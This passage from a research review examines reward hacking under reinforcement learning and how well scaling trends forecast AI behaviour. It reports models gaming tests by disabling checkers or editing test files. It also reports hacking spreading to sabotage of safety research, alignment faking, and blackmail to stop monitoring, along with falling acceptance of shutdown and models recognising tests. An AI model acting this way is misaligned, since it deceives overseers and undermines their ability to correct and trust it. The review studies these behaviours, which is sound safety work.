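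The cheating also spread to a different set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that did so by cheating rose from about 3% before the training to 38% after it. The model had learned to disable the checker in the puzzle, but on the new problems it cheated by writing programs that returned the expected answers. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI judge identified the cheating, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

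*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of reward hacking. In one, the model inherits any hacking from its base model, and reinforcement learning is robust to grading mistakes. In the other, reinforcement learning amplifies hacking. The puzzle experiment supports parts of both, because most of the models needed an earlier source of cheating, and reinforcement learning then made the cheating far more common.

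The pattern of the grader's mistakes probably matters too. *Wrong the Same Way* reports that hacking increased as the same exploit worked on more of the prompts, and that this effect disappeared when a separate copy of the model was trained for each prompt. A grader that makes unrelated mistakes may therefore do less harm than one with a single loophole that works on every prompt.

### Thinking and non-thinking models with the same flawed reward

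Written reasoning could also make hacking easier to discover. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested this by deliberately building a flaw into the scoring. They prepared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one that thinks before answering and one that doesn't, and trained both by reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests. A neural network scored the answers, and the researchers added a bonus to any answer containing the word "absolutely".

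| Training step | Answers with "absolutely", non-thinking model | Answers with "absolutely", thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The thinking model found the bonus sooner, but both models ended up using the word in nearly every answer. At step 70, the thinking model hacked five times as often as the other, which would have suggested that thinking makes hacking much more common. By step 100, there was almost no difference between them. Finished models can differ in the same way if their developers stopped training at different points.

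This flaw is very easy to exploit because the model only has to add one word. Thinking might make a lasting difference when an exploit requires planning. Under the ordinary reward without the bonus, the two models picked up somewhat different habits. The non-thinking model added more bullet points, and the thinking model praised its own answers more often.

### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

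Reward hacking in training can also lead to misbehaviour that no grader rewarded. In a 2025 study of Anthropic's production training environments, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with known loopholes. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to hack also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be better aligned than they were.

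MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented this spread by changing the training prompt to describe reward hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to hack but did not become misaligned more broadly. One plausible explanation is that hacking teaches a model to be the kind of model that breaks rules only when it goes against the model's instructions.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems from ImpossibleBench. Their prompts included hints about the available hacks, so the experiment tests the effects of hacking, not whether a model would discover it unaided. They ran the training five times per condition. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. These models also scored higher on tests of other misconduct, such as blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system or framing a colleague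 for breaking financial rules.

Models trained on a version of the tasks without loopholes showed no increase in wider misbehaviour, so reinforcement learning on these problems didn't cause that misbehaviour by itself. Models whose prompts permitted hacking scored about as well as models that had never learned to hack.

The effect of the prompt is less certain than the spread. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from the prompt. Differences in the exact wording, the model or the training environment could explain the disagreement.

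Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread before reinforcement learning started. They fine-tuned the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful and compatible with good behaviour. The model then described hacking favourably and defended that view in debate. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. A developer who relied on the model's stated views before reinforcement learning would have predicted that it would become less misaligned than those models.

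### How much is due to flawed rewards?

In the Qwen3-4B experiment, reinforcement learning produced about 0% hacking when the reward had no loophole and 79% when it had one. But the loophole had almost no effect until reinforcement learning rewarded its use. Since neither was enough on its own, it makes no sense to divide the 79% between them.

It is harder to say how much of the increase in hacking by commercial models came from flawed rewards. Anthropic traced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating to hacks that its training had rewarded, and such rewards probably explain much of the cheating by other reasoning models too. However, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that a model might also hack because reasoning training gave it a general style of thinking, even if no grader had rewarded a hack. They couldn't separate these explanations because they lacked access to the developers' training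 tasks.

The near-zero rate after training without a loophole is only limited evidence against the second explanation. That training lasted 200 steps, on a small model that didn't write out its reasoning, and the researchers checked for only one exploit. R1-Zero's training lasted 10,400 steps and encouraged very long reasoning. Such training could increase a model's tendency to cheat even with sound graders, and none of these experiments tested that.

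Greater capability is at most a partial explanation. A model needs enough skill to use a loophole, but the models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in these experiments already had enough for simple ones. Beyond that level, greater capability can reduce cheating by making honest work more successful. This would also fit Kaplan's audit, in which the Claude models with stronger base models behaved better.

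## Does longer reasoning at answer time change behaviour predictably?

A model's behaviour can change without further training if users let it reason for longer or make more attempts. Trends fitted to size or pretraining loss can't predict such changes.

### Three ways to use more computation

A model can reason for longer, make more attempts, or search for an answer by extending only the most promising partial solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating these methods as interchangeable uses of one compute budget, because they fail in different ways.

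Capability often improves quite regularly with more computation. AISI found that success rates on cybersecurity tasks rose by about the same amount each time it doubled the number of tokens per attempt. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested an open model on a set of software problems. The model solved 15.9% of the problems when it had one attempt at each, and 56% when it had 250 attempts and at least one had to succeed.

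The reasoning setting a user chooses is a poor measure of how long a model reasons. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a budget of either 4,000 or 32,000 thinking tokens per request. The model used a median of 18,600 thinking tokens to produce a first program with the smaller budget and 17,800 with the larger one. The budget capped each request separately, and the model typically used about 400 tokens per turn, so it rarely came near either cap. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), raising the effort setting from low to high hardly changed the length of two models' reasoning on arithmetic.

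### Reasoning effort and reward hacking

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also ran six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at low and high reasoning effort. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant a budget of 2,480 tokens and high effort meant 16,000. The other three used their developers' low and high settings.

All six models hacked more at high effort, which would happen by chance about one time in 64 if effort had no effect. The increase was largest for OpenAI's models. For three of the six, the error bars at the two settings overlapped, so their individual increases are uncertain. Longer reasoning may have a larger effect than was measured, because a model that rarely used up the low budget would have behaved much the same with the high one.

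The average also hides differences between tasks. Every model hacked less at high effort in at least one setting. In the sales task with the unmet quota, the Claude models hacked less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hacked more.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning could reduce reward hacking if a model exploits tasks on impulse and its reasoning is mostly well intentioned, because it has a chance to reconsider, but could increase hacking that is deliberate by giving the model time to notice and plan an exploit. There is some evidence for deliberate hacking, as Thaman found that the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the exploit in 72% of reward hacking episodes. But a model can write a justification for something it would have done anyway.

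Both mechanisms may operate in the same model. The two Claude models hacked at least as often with reasoning switched off as at any other setting. Their hacking fell when they began to reason and rose again when they reasoned more. A forecaster who extrapolated from only low and high effort would have predicted less hacking with no reasoning than at low effort, but there was more.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

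In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues built tasks to find cases where models do worse when they reason for longer. They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. One was to ask for more or less reasoning. The other was to let the model choose, collect five answers to each question and compare the shorter answers with the longer ones.

In the simplest task, the model must count fruits, for example an apple and an orange, when the prompt also contains irrelevant probabilities or computer code. In another, it must estimate a student's grade from facts such as hours of study and sleep. The third is a logic puzzle in which the model must match people to their properties.

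| Task | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant probabilities | Falls from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Mostly stable | Falls from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only when the model chooses the length |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Falls from nearly 100% to about 80% when asked to reason more | Improves when asked to reason more | Little change |
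| Predicting grades without examples | Worse when asked to reason more | No clear trend | Mixed |
| Logic puzzles, when the model chooses the length | Worse | Worse | Worse, with the sharpest fall |

The Claude models became distracted by irrelevant details. o3 mostly ignored those but did badly on trivial questions worded like famous paradoxes, apparently because it tried to apply the complicated solution it had learned. Adding distractions made o3 more accurate on these questions, since they made the paradox harder to recognise. On the grades task, Claude Opus 4 at first relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students' grades largely corrected this.

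The researchers designed these tasks to produce failures, so the tasks can't show how common such failures are. On several standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. But later work suggests that the problem also occurs outside artificial puzzles. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy rises at first as reasoning gets longer, but that models can then become repetitive and less accurate.

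Longer reasoning hardly reduced performance on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. We therefore can't predict what will go wrong when a model reasons for longer from the weaknesses known to grow with model size.

Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of safety questions from the study led by Ethan Perez. As reasoning increased, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71% to 72% for R1. Sonnet 4's output also often included doubts about whether the preference it expressed was real. Most of the other safety results were flat or noisy, and the researchers focused on the questions about being switched off because the trends there were clear. With so many combinations of models and questions, one striking trend is weak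 evidence of a general rule.

### Do failures become less consistent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails keeps making the same mistake or makes a different one each time. The work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. For example, the measure can be applied to a single programming test scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

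| How often the model passes | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Nine times in ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

The model that passes nine times in ten has by far the highest incoherence, although few people would call it incoherent. RobertM makes a similar objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, where he points out that a model with a tiny error counts as highly incoherent if most of that error is variance. In the discussion of that post, one of the paper's researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name and revised the accompanying blog post. He still maintained that the link between incoherence and task length was extremely robust.

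That link appeared in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. On questions where the models reasoned for longer, variance made up more of their error. Harder questions could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate but more incoherent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests an explanation that this comparison doesn't rule out, which is that for many questions a long argument can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one can. If so, the pattern comes from the questions and is weak evidence about the models.

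Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. A model may write more because it is stuck, so a correlation between long answers and failures doesn't mean that a larger budget would cause more failures. The same explanation would fit R1's results on the counting task, where accuracy fell sharply with the length R1 chose but not with the length the researchers requested. It doesn't fit the results for Claude Opus 4, which got worse in both cases.

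None of this is much reassurance about reward hacking. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had essentially sound targets, and they expect a badly specified training objective to produce consistent errors, which count as bias. For example, if a model changes the test file every time, its failures have no variance.

### Many attempts at one task

The effect of repeated attempts is easier to calculate. If one attempt finds an exploit with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts finds it is

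1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2% and k = 50, this gives a 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64% chance that at least one of the 50 runs finds the exploit.

The formula applies to one task at a time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average success rate over many tasks can grow much more slowly, because some tasks have a far lower chance of success than others. Two sets of tasks with the same average success rate of 2% per attempt can therefore have very different success rates after fifty attempts.

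| How the 2% average arises | At least one exploit in 50 attempts, averaged over tasks |
|---|---|
| 2% on every task | 64% |
| 4% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 44% |
| 20% on a tenth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 10% |
| 100% on one task in fifty, 0% on the rest | 2% |

A tester therefore needs the success rate for each task as well as the average. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the spread of single-attempt success rates and used it to predict the results of many attempts. On artificial data with a known answer, their estimate of the rate of improvement had about a tenth of the usual method's error.

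What happens to the attempts afterwards also matters. Suppose a user runs the model until one attempt passes an automatic test and keeps that attempt. If honest work never passes, 64% of tasks with a 2% exploit rate will end in an exploit within fifty attempts. If honest work passes half the time, the first result to pass will be an exploit in only

0.02 / (0.50 + 0.02) ≈ 4%

of cases. If the user instead takes the most common answer, a 2% exploit will almost never win as long as the honest attempts mostly agree. The same fifty attempts can make cheating much more common in the final results or nearly eliminate it.

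When an agent sees the result of each attempt, its attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. The agent might learn from the feedback how to fool the grader, or it might find an honest solution sooner.

### Testing at one budget and deploying at another

A test with a small token budget can miss what a model does when a customer lets it use more tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cybersecurity task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, from roughly 2 hours to 14. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A test with a smaller budget would also miss an exploit that takes that many tokens.

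The token budget also affects the estimated rate of progress. For models released over the preceding year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra computation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models usually did better at large budgets on other kinds of task too, but the best way to use the tokens varied by task. Parallel attempts helped most on medical and expert questions, and least when an agent had to work in a persistent environment such as a software project.

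Deployment also involves far more requests than any test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from a test to that larger number of requests. They estimated the probability that each test request would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They then transformed the ten highest probabilities, fitted a straight line relating the transformed values to the logarithm of the number of requests, and extended the line.

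When 900 requests were used to forecast the risk from 90,000 attempts to obtain dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is rough, but useful for a behaviour that might never appear in the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) later used 30% of a set of 7,725 requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, and found the approximation reliable.

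Jones and colleagues assume that requests in deployment resemble those in the test. They hold the model fixed and extrapolate only the number of requests. If a developer raises the reasoning budget after the test, the probability for each request may change. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' results show that it can go up on one task and down on another, so the developer would have to measure the probabilities again at the new budget before extrapolating.

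## Why can a trend across size miss what new training introduces?

A trend across model size can fit every past result and still fail when the training changes. If all the older models were trained the same way, their results contain no information about the effect of changing the training. If their training did vary, the differences may have been much smaller than the new change. Reinforcement learning also favours different behaviour from pretraining, and a test written for older models may measure something different in newer ones.

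Some researchers have proposed getting around the problem by sampling the base model many times or by replacing size with a measure of capability. Both methods work for some purposes.

### No data on the new training

Suppose a forecaster in early 2024 writes

cheating rate = a + b × log(size) + c × reinforcement learning

where the last variable is the amount of outcome-based reinforcement learning. If none of the models in the data had any, the last term is zero for all of them, whatever the value of c. A c of 0 and a c of 50 fit the data equally well, and testing more models of the same kind won't help. Leaving the term out gives the same forecast as setting c to 0, although nothing in the data supports that choice.

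The forecaster can't see this in the error bars, which describe only the uncertainty about a and b. That uncertainty can be very small if there are many models.

Variation in training doesn't help either if training always changes with size. When every larger model also gets more reinforcement learning, many combinations of b and c fit the data about equally well, so the forecast holds only as long as developers keep increasing both together.

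A toy model of reward hacking shows how misleading a good fit can be. Three things must happen for a model to hack a task:

hacking rate = chance of an opportunity × chance of noticing it × chance of taking it

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Model and setting | Opportunity | Noticing | Taking | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, chat only | About 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | About 0% |
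| Medium model, chat only | About 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | About 0% |
| Large model, chat only | About 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 | About 0% |
| Large model with tools | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Large model with tools, after reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 12% |

In a chat, there are usually no test files to change and no scoring program to read, so models of every size show hacking rates near zero. If a tester asks each model 1,000 questions and sees no hacking, the true rate for each is probably below about 0.3%. The fitted trend is a flat line with narrow error bars. The 12% rate in the last row is 40 times that limit, even though the chat results were accurate for chats.

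In this example, larger models were better at noticing opportunities to hack, but the lack of opportunities hid the effect of size. With tools and the same reinforcement learning, the small model would hack 3% of the time and the large one 12%. Reinforcement learning multiplies the large model's hacking rate by 12 when the model has tools, but a researcher who studied the training's effect in chats would find no effect.

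Each of the three factors can change a lot. o3 cheated far more on tasks where agents can read the scoring program. A strict instruction nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one test, mostly by making it less willing to cheat when it had the opportunity.

The chance of noticing can also change during a single session. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games, and could find a hidden solution. Two of the five models never hacked in this set-up. The other three often needed several games to discover the hack, but after using it once they almost always used it again. A test with only one game would have missed most of this behavior.

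### Outside the range of the data

Before 2024, developers used some reinforcement learning, but very little compared with pretraining. A forecaster could have measured the effect of that small amount and extrapolated to much larger amounts, but this would have been risky because very different curves can look the same over a short range.

Suppose that 1.00% of a model's answers show some behaviour before reinforcement learning, 1.10% after one unit of it and 1.21% after two. A straight line through the first two points gives 1.20% for the third, and it would take millions of answers to tell 1.20% from 1.21%. After 40 units, the line gives 5%, while a curve that grows by a tenth with each unit gives 45%. Extrapolating from small amounts of training to large ones always involves choosing between curves like these.

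A sudden change of strategy, like those Pan and colleagues saw in their simulated agents, is harder still to forecast.

### What reinforcement learning selects

If few programmers in the training data tamper with their tests, a base model will rarely do so. But reinforcement learning makes an answer that scores well more common, even if it was rare at first.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 uses an exploit, so the odds are 1 to 999, and that each update multiplies those odds by 1.1. Even odds require 1.1^n to reach 999, so

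n = log(999) / log(1.1) ≈ 72.5

The exploit reaches even odds after about 73 updates.

| Updates | Odds of the exploit | Share of answers that use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 1 to 92 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 1 to 8.5 | 10.5% |
| 73 | About even | 51% |
| 100 | 13.8 to 1 | 93% |

The factor of 1.1 is illustrative, since real updates vary and depend on how many other answers succeed. But the calculation shows that an exploit can stay rare for many updates and then take over quickly. Someone who checked after 25 updates would find it in about 1% of answers.

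By the same rule, an exploit that started at one in a million would need about 145 updates, only twice as many. In practice it would probably take much longer, because training can't reinforce an exploit the model hasn't tried. If the model writes 256 answers per update, an exploit that occurs in one in 1,000 answers appears about once every four updates. At one in a million, it appears about once every 3,900 updates, so the model would probably never try it in a run of a few hundred.

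A model's size can affect how likely a behavior is before reinforcement learning and how quickly that likelihood grows during it. A trend fitted to models that had no reinforcement learning contains no information about the speed of that growth.

### When the old test measures something else

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A change in training can remove that validity even if the test stays the same.

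When a base model passes a programming test, it usually means the program works on the tested cases. After reinforcement learning, it may also mean that the model changed the test. Both models' scores can still be plotted on one chart, but a rise in the pass rate can now come from better programming or more cheating. Tests of behaviour have a similar problem if newer models can recognise them, as Claude Fable 5.2 apparently can. A low cheating rate may then partly reflect how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

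Post-training on the tested tasks can also make performance appear more predictable, according to a 2024 study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). A trend may then fit closely because developers prepared their models for the test in similar ways.

### Could sampling the base model replace the trend?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more common, a developer could forecast what it will bring out by asking the base model to do each task hundreds of times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, provided the best-known evidence for this view. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by counting the problems each could solve at least once in a given number of attempts. These are their results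 for Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics problems it trained on:

| Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Training more than quadrupled the success rate for single attempts but slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. On the 2024 AIME competition, a different trained version of the same model solved 19 of the 30 problems within 1,024 attempts, while the base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems and found that most of the base model's successes were not lucky guesses.

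The pattern has exceptions even in the paper's own data. On an easier test, models trained with six different algorithms all still solved slightly more problems than the base model at 256 attempts, although every model solved more than 96% of them.

More recent experiments in mathematics mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a model's single most likely answer got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. But longer training may also add modest improvements in reasoning.

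Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a base model and its trained version scored nearly the same on 120 competition problems when given 256 attempts (61.6% and 61.4%). They then let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in single-attempt accuracy.

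Reinforcement learning may need to change very few decisions, but it isn't easy to guess which ones. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" according to a fixed rule, its accuracy fell from 10% to 4.5%. They also note that a limited number of attempts can't reveal everything a model can write.

Other researchers dispute the idea that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that staged reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate to 100% on one family of puzzles, and presents this as evidence that models can discover new strategies. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collected problems that base models fail to solve even with many attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved only a modest share of them, but the paper suggests that the base models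 may well be able to learn the solutions, and that the trained models may have fallen short because they didn't explore enough in training.

The disagreement matters most for agents. Yue and colleagues studied single-answer tasks and suggested that training over many steps might produce different results. Two later studies indicate that it does. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning let models combine several tool calls to complete tasks that the base model couldn't complete within the same limits on attempts and steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained model stayed ahead of the base model as the number of attempts grew. Sampling the base model therefore seems least reliable for agents, which also have the most opportunities to hack.

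Many exploits are simpler than an honest solution to a hard problem, so the base model probably produces some of them already. A developer can find these by sampling from the base model, if it has the same tools and grader as in training. For a 95% chance of seeing an exploit at least once, the developer needs about 3/p answers, where p is the fraction of answers that contain the exploit. That is about 3,300 answers at the 0.09% rate of the Qwen3-4B model in the loophole experiment, and 3 million at a rate of one in a million. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in training, so a long run can come across exploits that any practical test would miss.

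EleutherAI has investigated importance sampling, a method that takes less compute. Testers make hacks artificially common, then correct for this to estimate the natural rate. If that rate were many orders of magnitude below one hack per training run, the run would be very unlikely to produce a model that hacks. There are so many ways to write a hack, though, that the samples can easily miss most of them, which makes the estimate unreliable.

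Even an accurate rate of hacking before training wouldn't be enough to predict the result. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems and noted when at least half of the answers became hacks. A model that hacked more before training sometimes took much longer to reach that point. For the same starting model, the timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem.

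In one of the two environments, the model could pass by satisfying only the examples in the prompt. At first, most answers that passed without solving the problem were ordinary faulty programs, and far fewer deliberately stored the expected results. Yet the stored answers eventually outnumbered the faulty programs. If the odds of an exploit grow at a constant rate, one that starts at one in 1,000 and grows by 5% per update needs 142 updates to reach even odds, while one that starts at one in 10,000 but grows by 20% needs only 51.

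Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues more generally that reward hacking depends on how training unfolds as well as on flaws in the reward. So sampling the base model can show developers some of the exploits to watch for, but not which of them will spread or how common they will become. Developers also can't do this sampling until the new base model and its training tasks exist, so it doesn't make forecasts from smaller, older models any more reliable.

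### Is capability a better axis than size?

One could also reply that although size is a poor guide, capability is still a useful one, however a model acquires it. On this view, two models that are equally good at reasoning and programming should do about equally well on a harder task that needs both, even if one gained those skills through pretraining and the other through reinforcement learning.

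Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed the best version of this approach in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Without training any new models, they collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other abilities.

They then used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying measures that could account for most of the variation in scores. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first combination, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation. The next two, which mainly reflected reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

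Within each family, the main measure rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same computation, so a formula based on computation alone worked poorly across them. Ruan and colleagues therefore predicted a model's accuracy on a new task from the three measures:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three capability measures. The weights w and the constant b are fitted to results from models already evaluated on the new test. The formula produces an S-shaped curve, so accuracy can stay near zero over a wide range of capability and then rise quickly.

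To test this, they fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate even for abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly, and much more accurate than predictions based on training computation. In May 2024 they published predictions for models that didn't exist yet. That September they compared those predictions with the results of 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions matched the results well. They also used weaker chatbots to predict GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks.

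Forecasters could still predict a good deal with this approach. Pretraining loss couldn't explain why o1 scored so much higher than GPT-4o, but o1's results on basic tests would already reflect much of its reasoning training. A forecaster could use those results to estimate its score on a new, expensive test.

However, the forecaster needs the new model's basic scores, so this method doesn't predict how capable the next model will be. Ruan and colleagues also tested mostly simple prompting methods and left fine-tuning and heavy use of computation at answer time to future work. Reinforcement learning may change capabilities in combinations that the older models never had. DeepSeek-R1 scored twice as high as DeepSeek-V3 on competition mathematics but slightly lower on factual questions in Chinese. Three measures fitted to older base models may not describe a model like R1 well.

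*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that models with similar pretraining computation can perform very differently after post-training. It therefore estimates the level that the best models reach for a given amount of computation, and examines how stable that level is over time. A developer can use this estimate to see what good post-training has achieved so far, but new methods can raise the level.

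*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a separate term for each model family to account for differences in design and training. This is sensible for families already in the data, but nobody can accurately estimate the term for a new family with a new kind of training before testing some of its models.

The tests themselves also pose a problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that observational scaling laws don't separate general ability from the quirks of individual benchmarks. Other statistical models do, but they ignore scale, so the paper investigates whether combining the two approaches would work better.

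The largest gap is between capability and behaviour. A curve based only on capability would predict nearly the same exploit rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o1, but only o1 used exploits in Thaman's main test. In the toy model, capability helps predict how likely an AI is to notice an opportunity, but not how often one arises or how likely the AI is to take it once noticed.

Adding a reward hacking test to the basic tests would not fix this if every older model scored zero on it. Principal component analysis captures only differences between models, so it would give the test no weight. The test would start to help only once the data included some models that hacked.

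## Can trends be fitted to reinforcement learning instead?

A developer can't use results from older models to measure the effect of training those models never had. But once reinforcement learning begins, the developer can record how the new model changes, fit a curve to the early results and extend it. Such curves forecast test scores fairly well when extended a short way. Forecasting reward hacking this way is much harder, though there has been some progress.

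### True score and distance from the starting model

The oldest of these curves comes from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied what happens when a model trains for too long against an imperfect grader. They needed more human ratings than they could afford, so they used a neural network with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and used reinforcement learning to train language models to score well with these graders.

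The true score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, a measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point. To calculate d, one takes the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become since training began, averages this over the trained model's answers, and takes the square root. For reinforcement learning, they fitted

true score = d × (α − β × log d)

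where α is the benefit of moving in the direction the grader rewards and β is the damage from the grader's mistakes. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7. By d = 7.4 it is back to zero, and beyond that the model is worse than when it started.

The constants changed smoothly with the size of the grader, so Gao and colleagues could predict how high the true score would get with a grader of a given size. They also tested a method in which the model writes n answers and the grader picks the best. They chose a formula for it using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula still fitted well when they checked it up to n = 60,000.

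The size of the language model being trained mattered much less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true score at almost the same distance, and the gap between the small grader's score and the true score was almost the same for both. But in the simulations by Pan and colleagues, larger agents often exploited a flawed reward more. Two model sizes are too few to establish whether size matters, and the graders were very different. A neural network grader makes many small mistakes, which a model can exploit gradually, while a program that checks code may have one loophole that a model either finds or doesn't.

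Gao and colleagues trained models to raise the small grader's score, but could not find a satisfactory formula for that score. Later work on reasoning models has mostly tried to predict that kind of score.

### A curve for one training run

The best-known recent formula comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted

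R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. R0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R0 to A, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

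Suppose that R0 = 0.3, A = 0.7, B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000.

| GPU-hours | Cmid / C | Predicted pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The second and third rows each add 0.16 for ten times the compute, and the last adds only 0.03.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. In the main test, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the later results followed it closely. They also used the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with a larger mixture-of-experts model to forecast its results up to 45,000. A power law, the kind of curve researchers use for pretraining loss, did much worse. Fitted to the same first half of the main run, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 1.0, while the S-shaped curve predicted 0.645. The run levelled off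 near 0.65.

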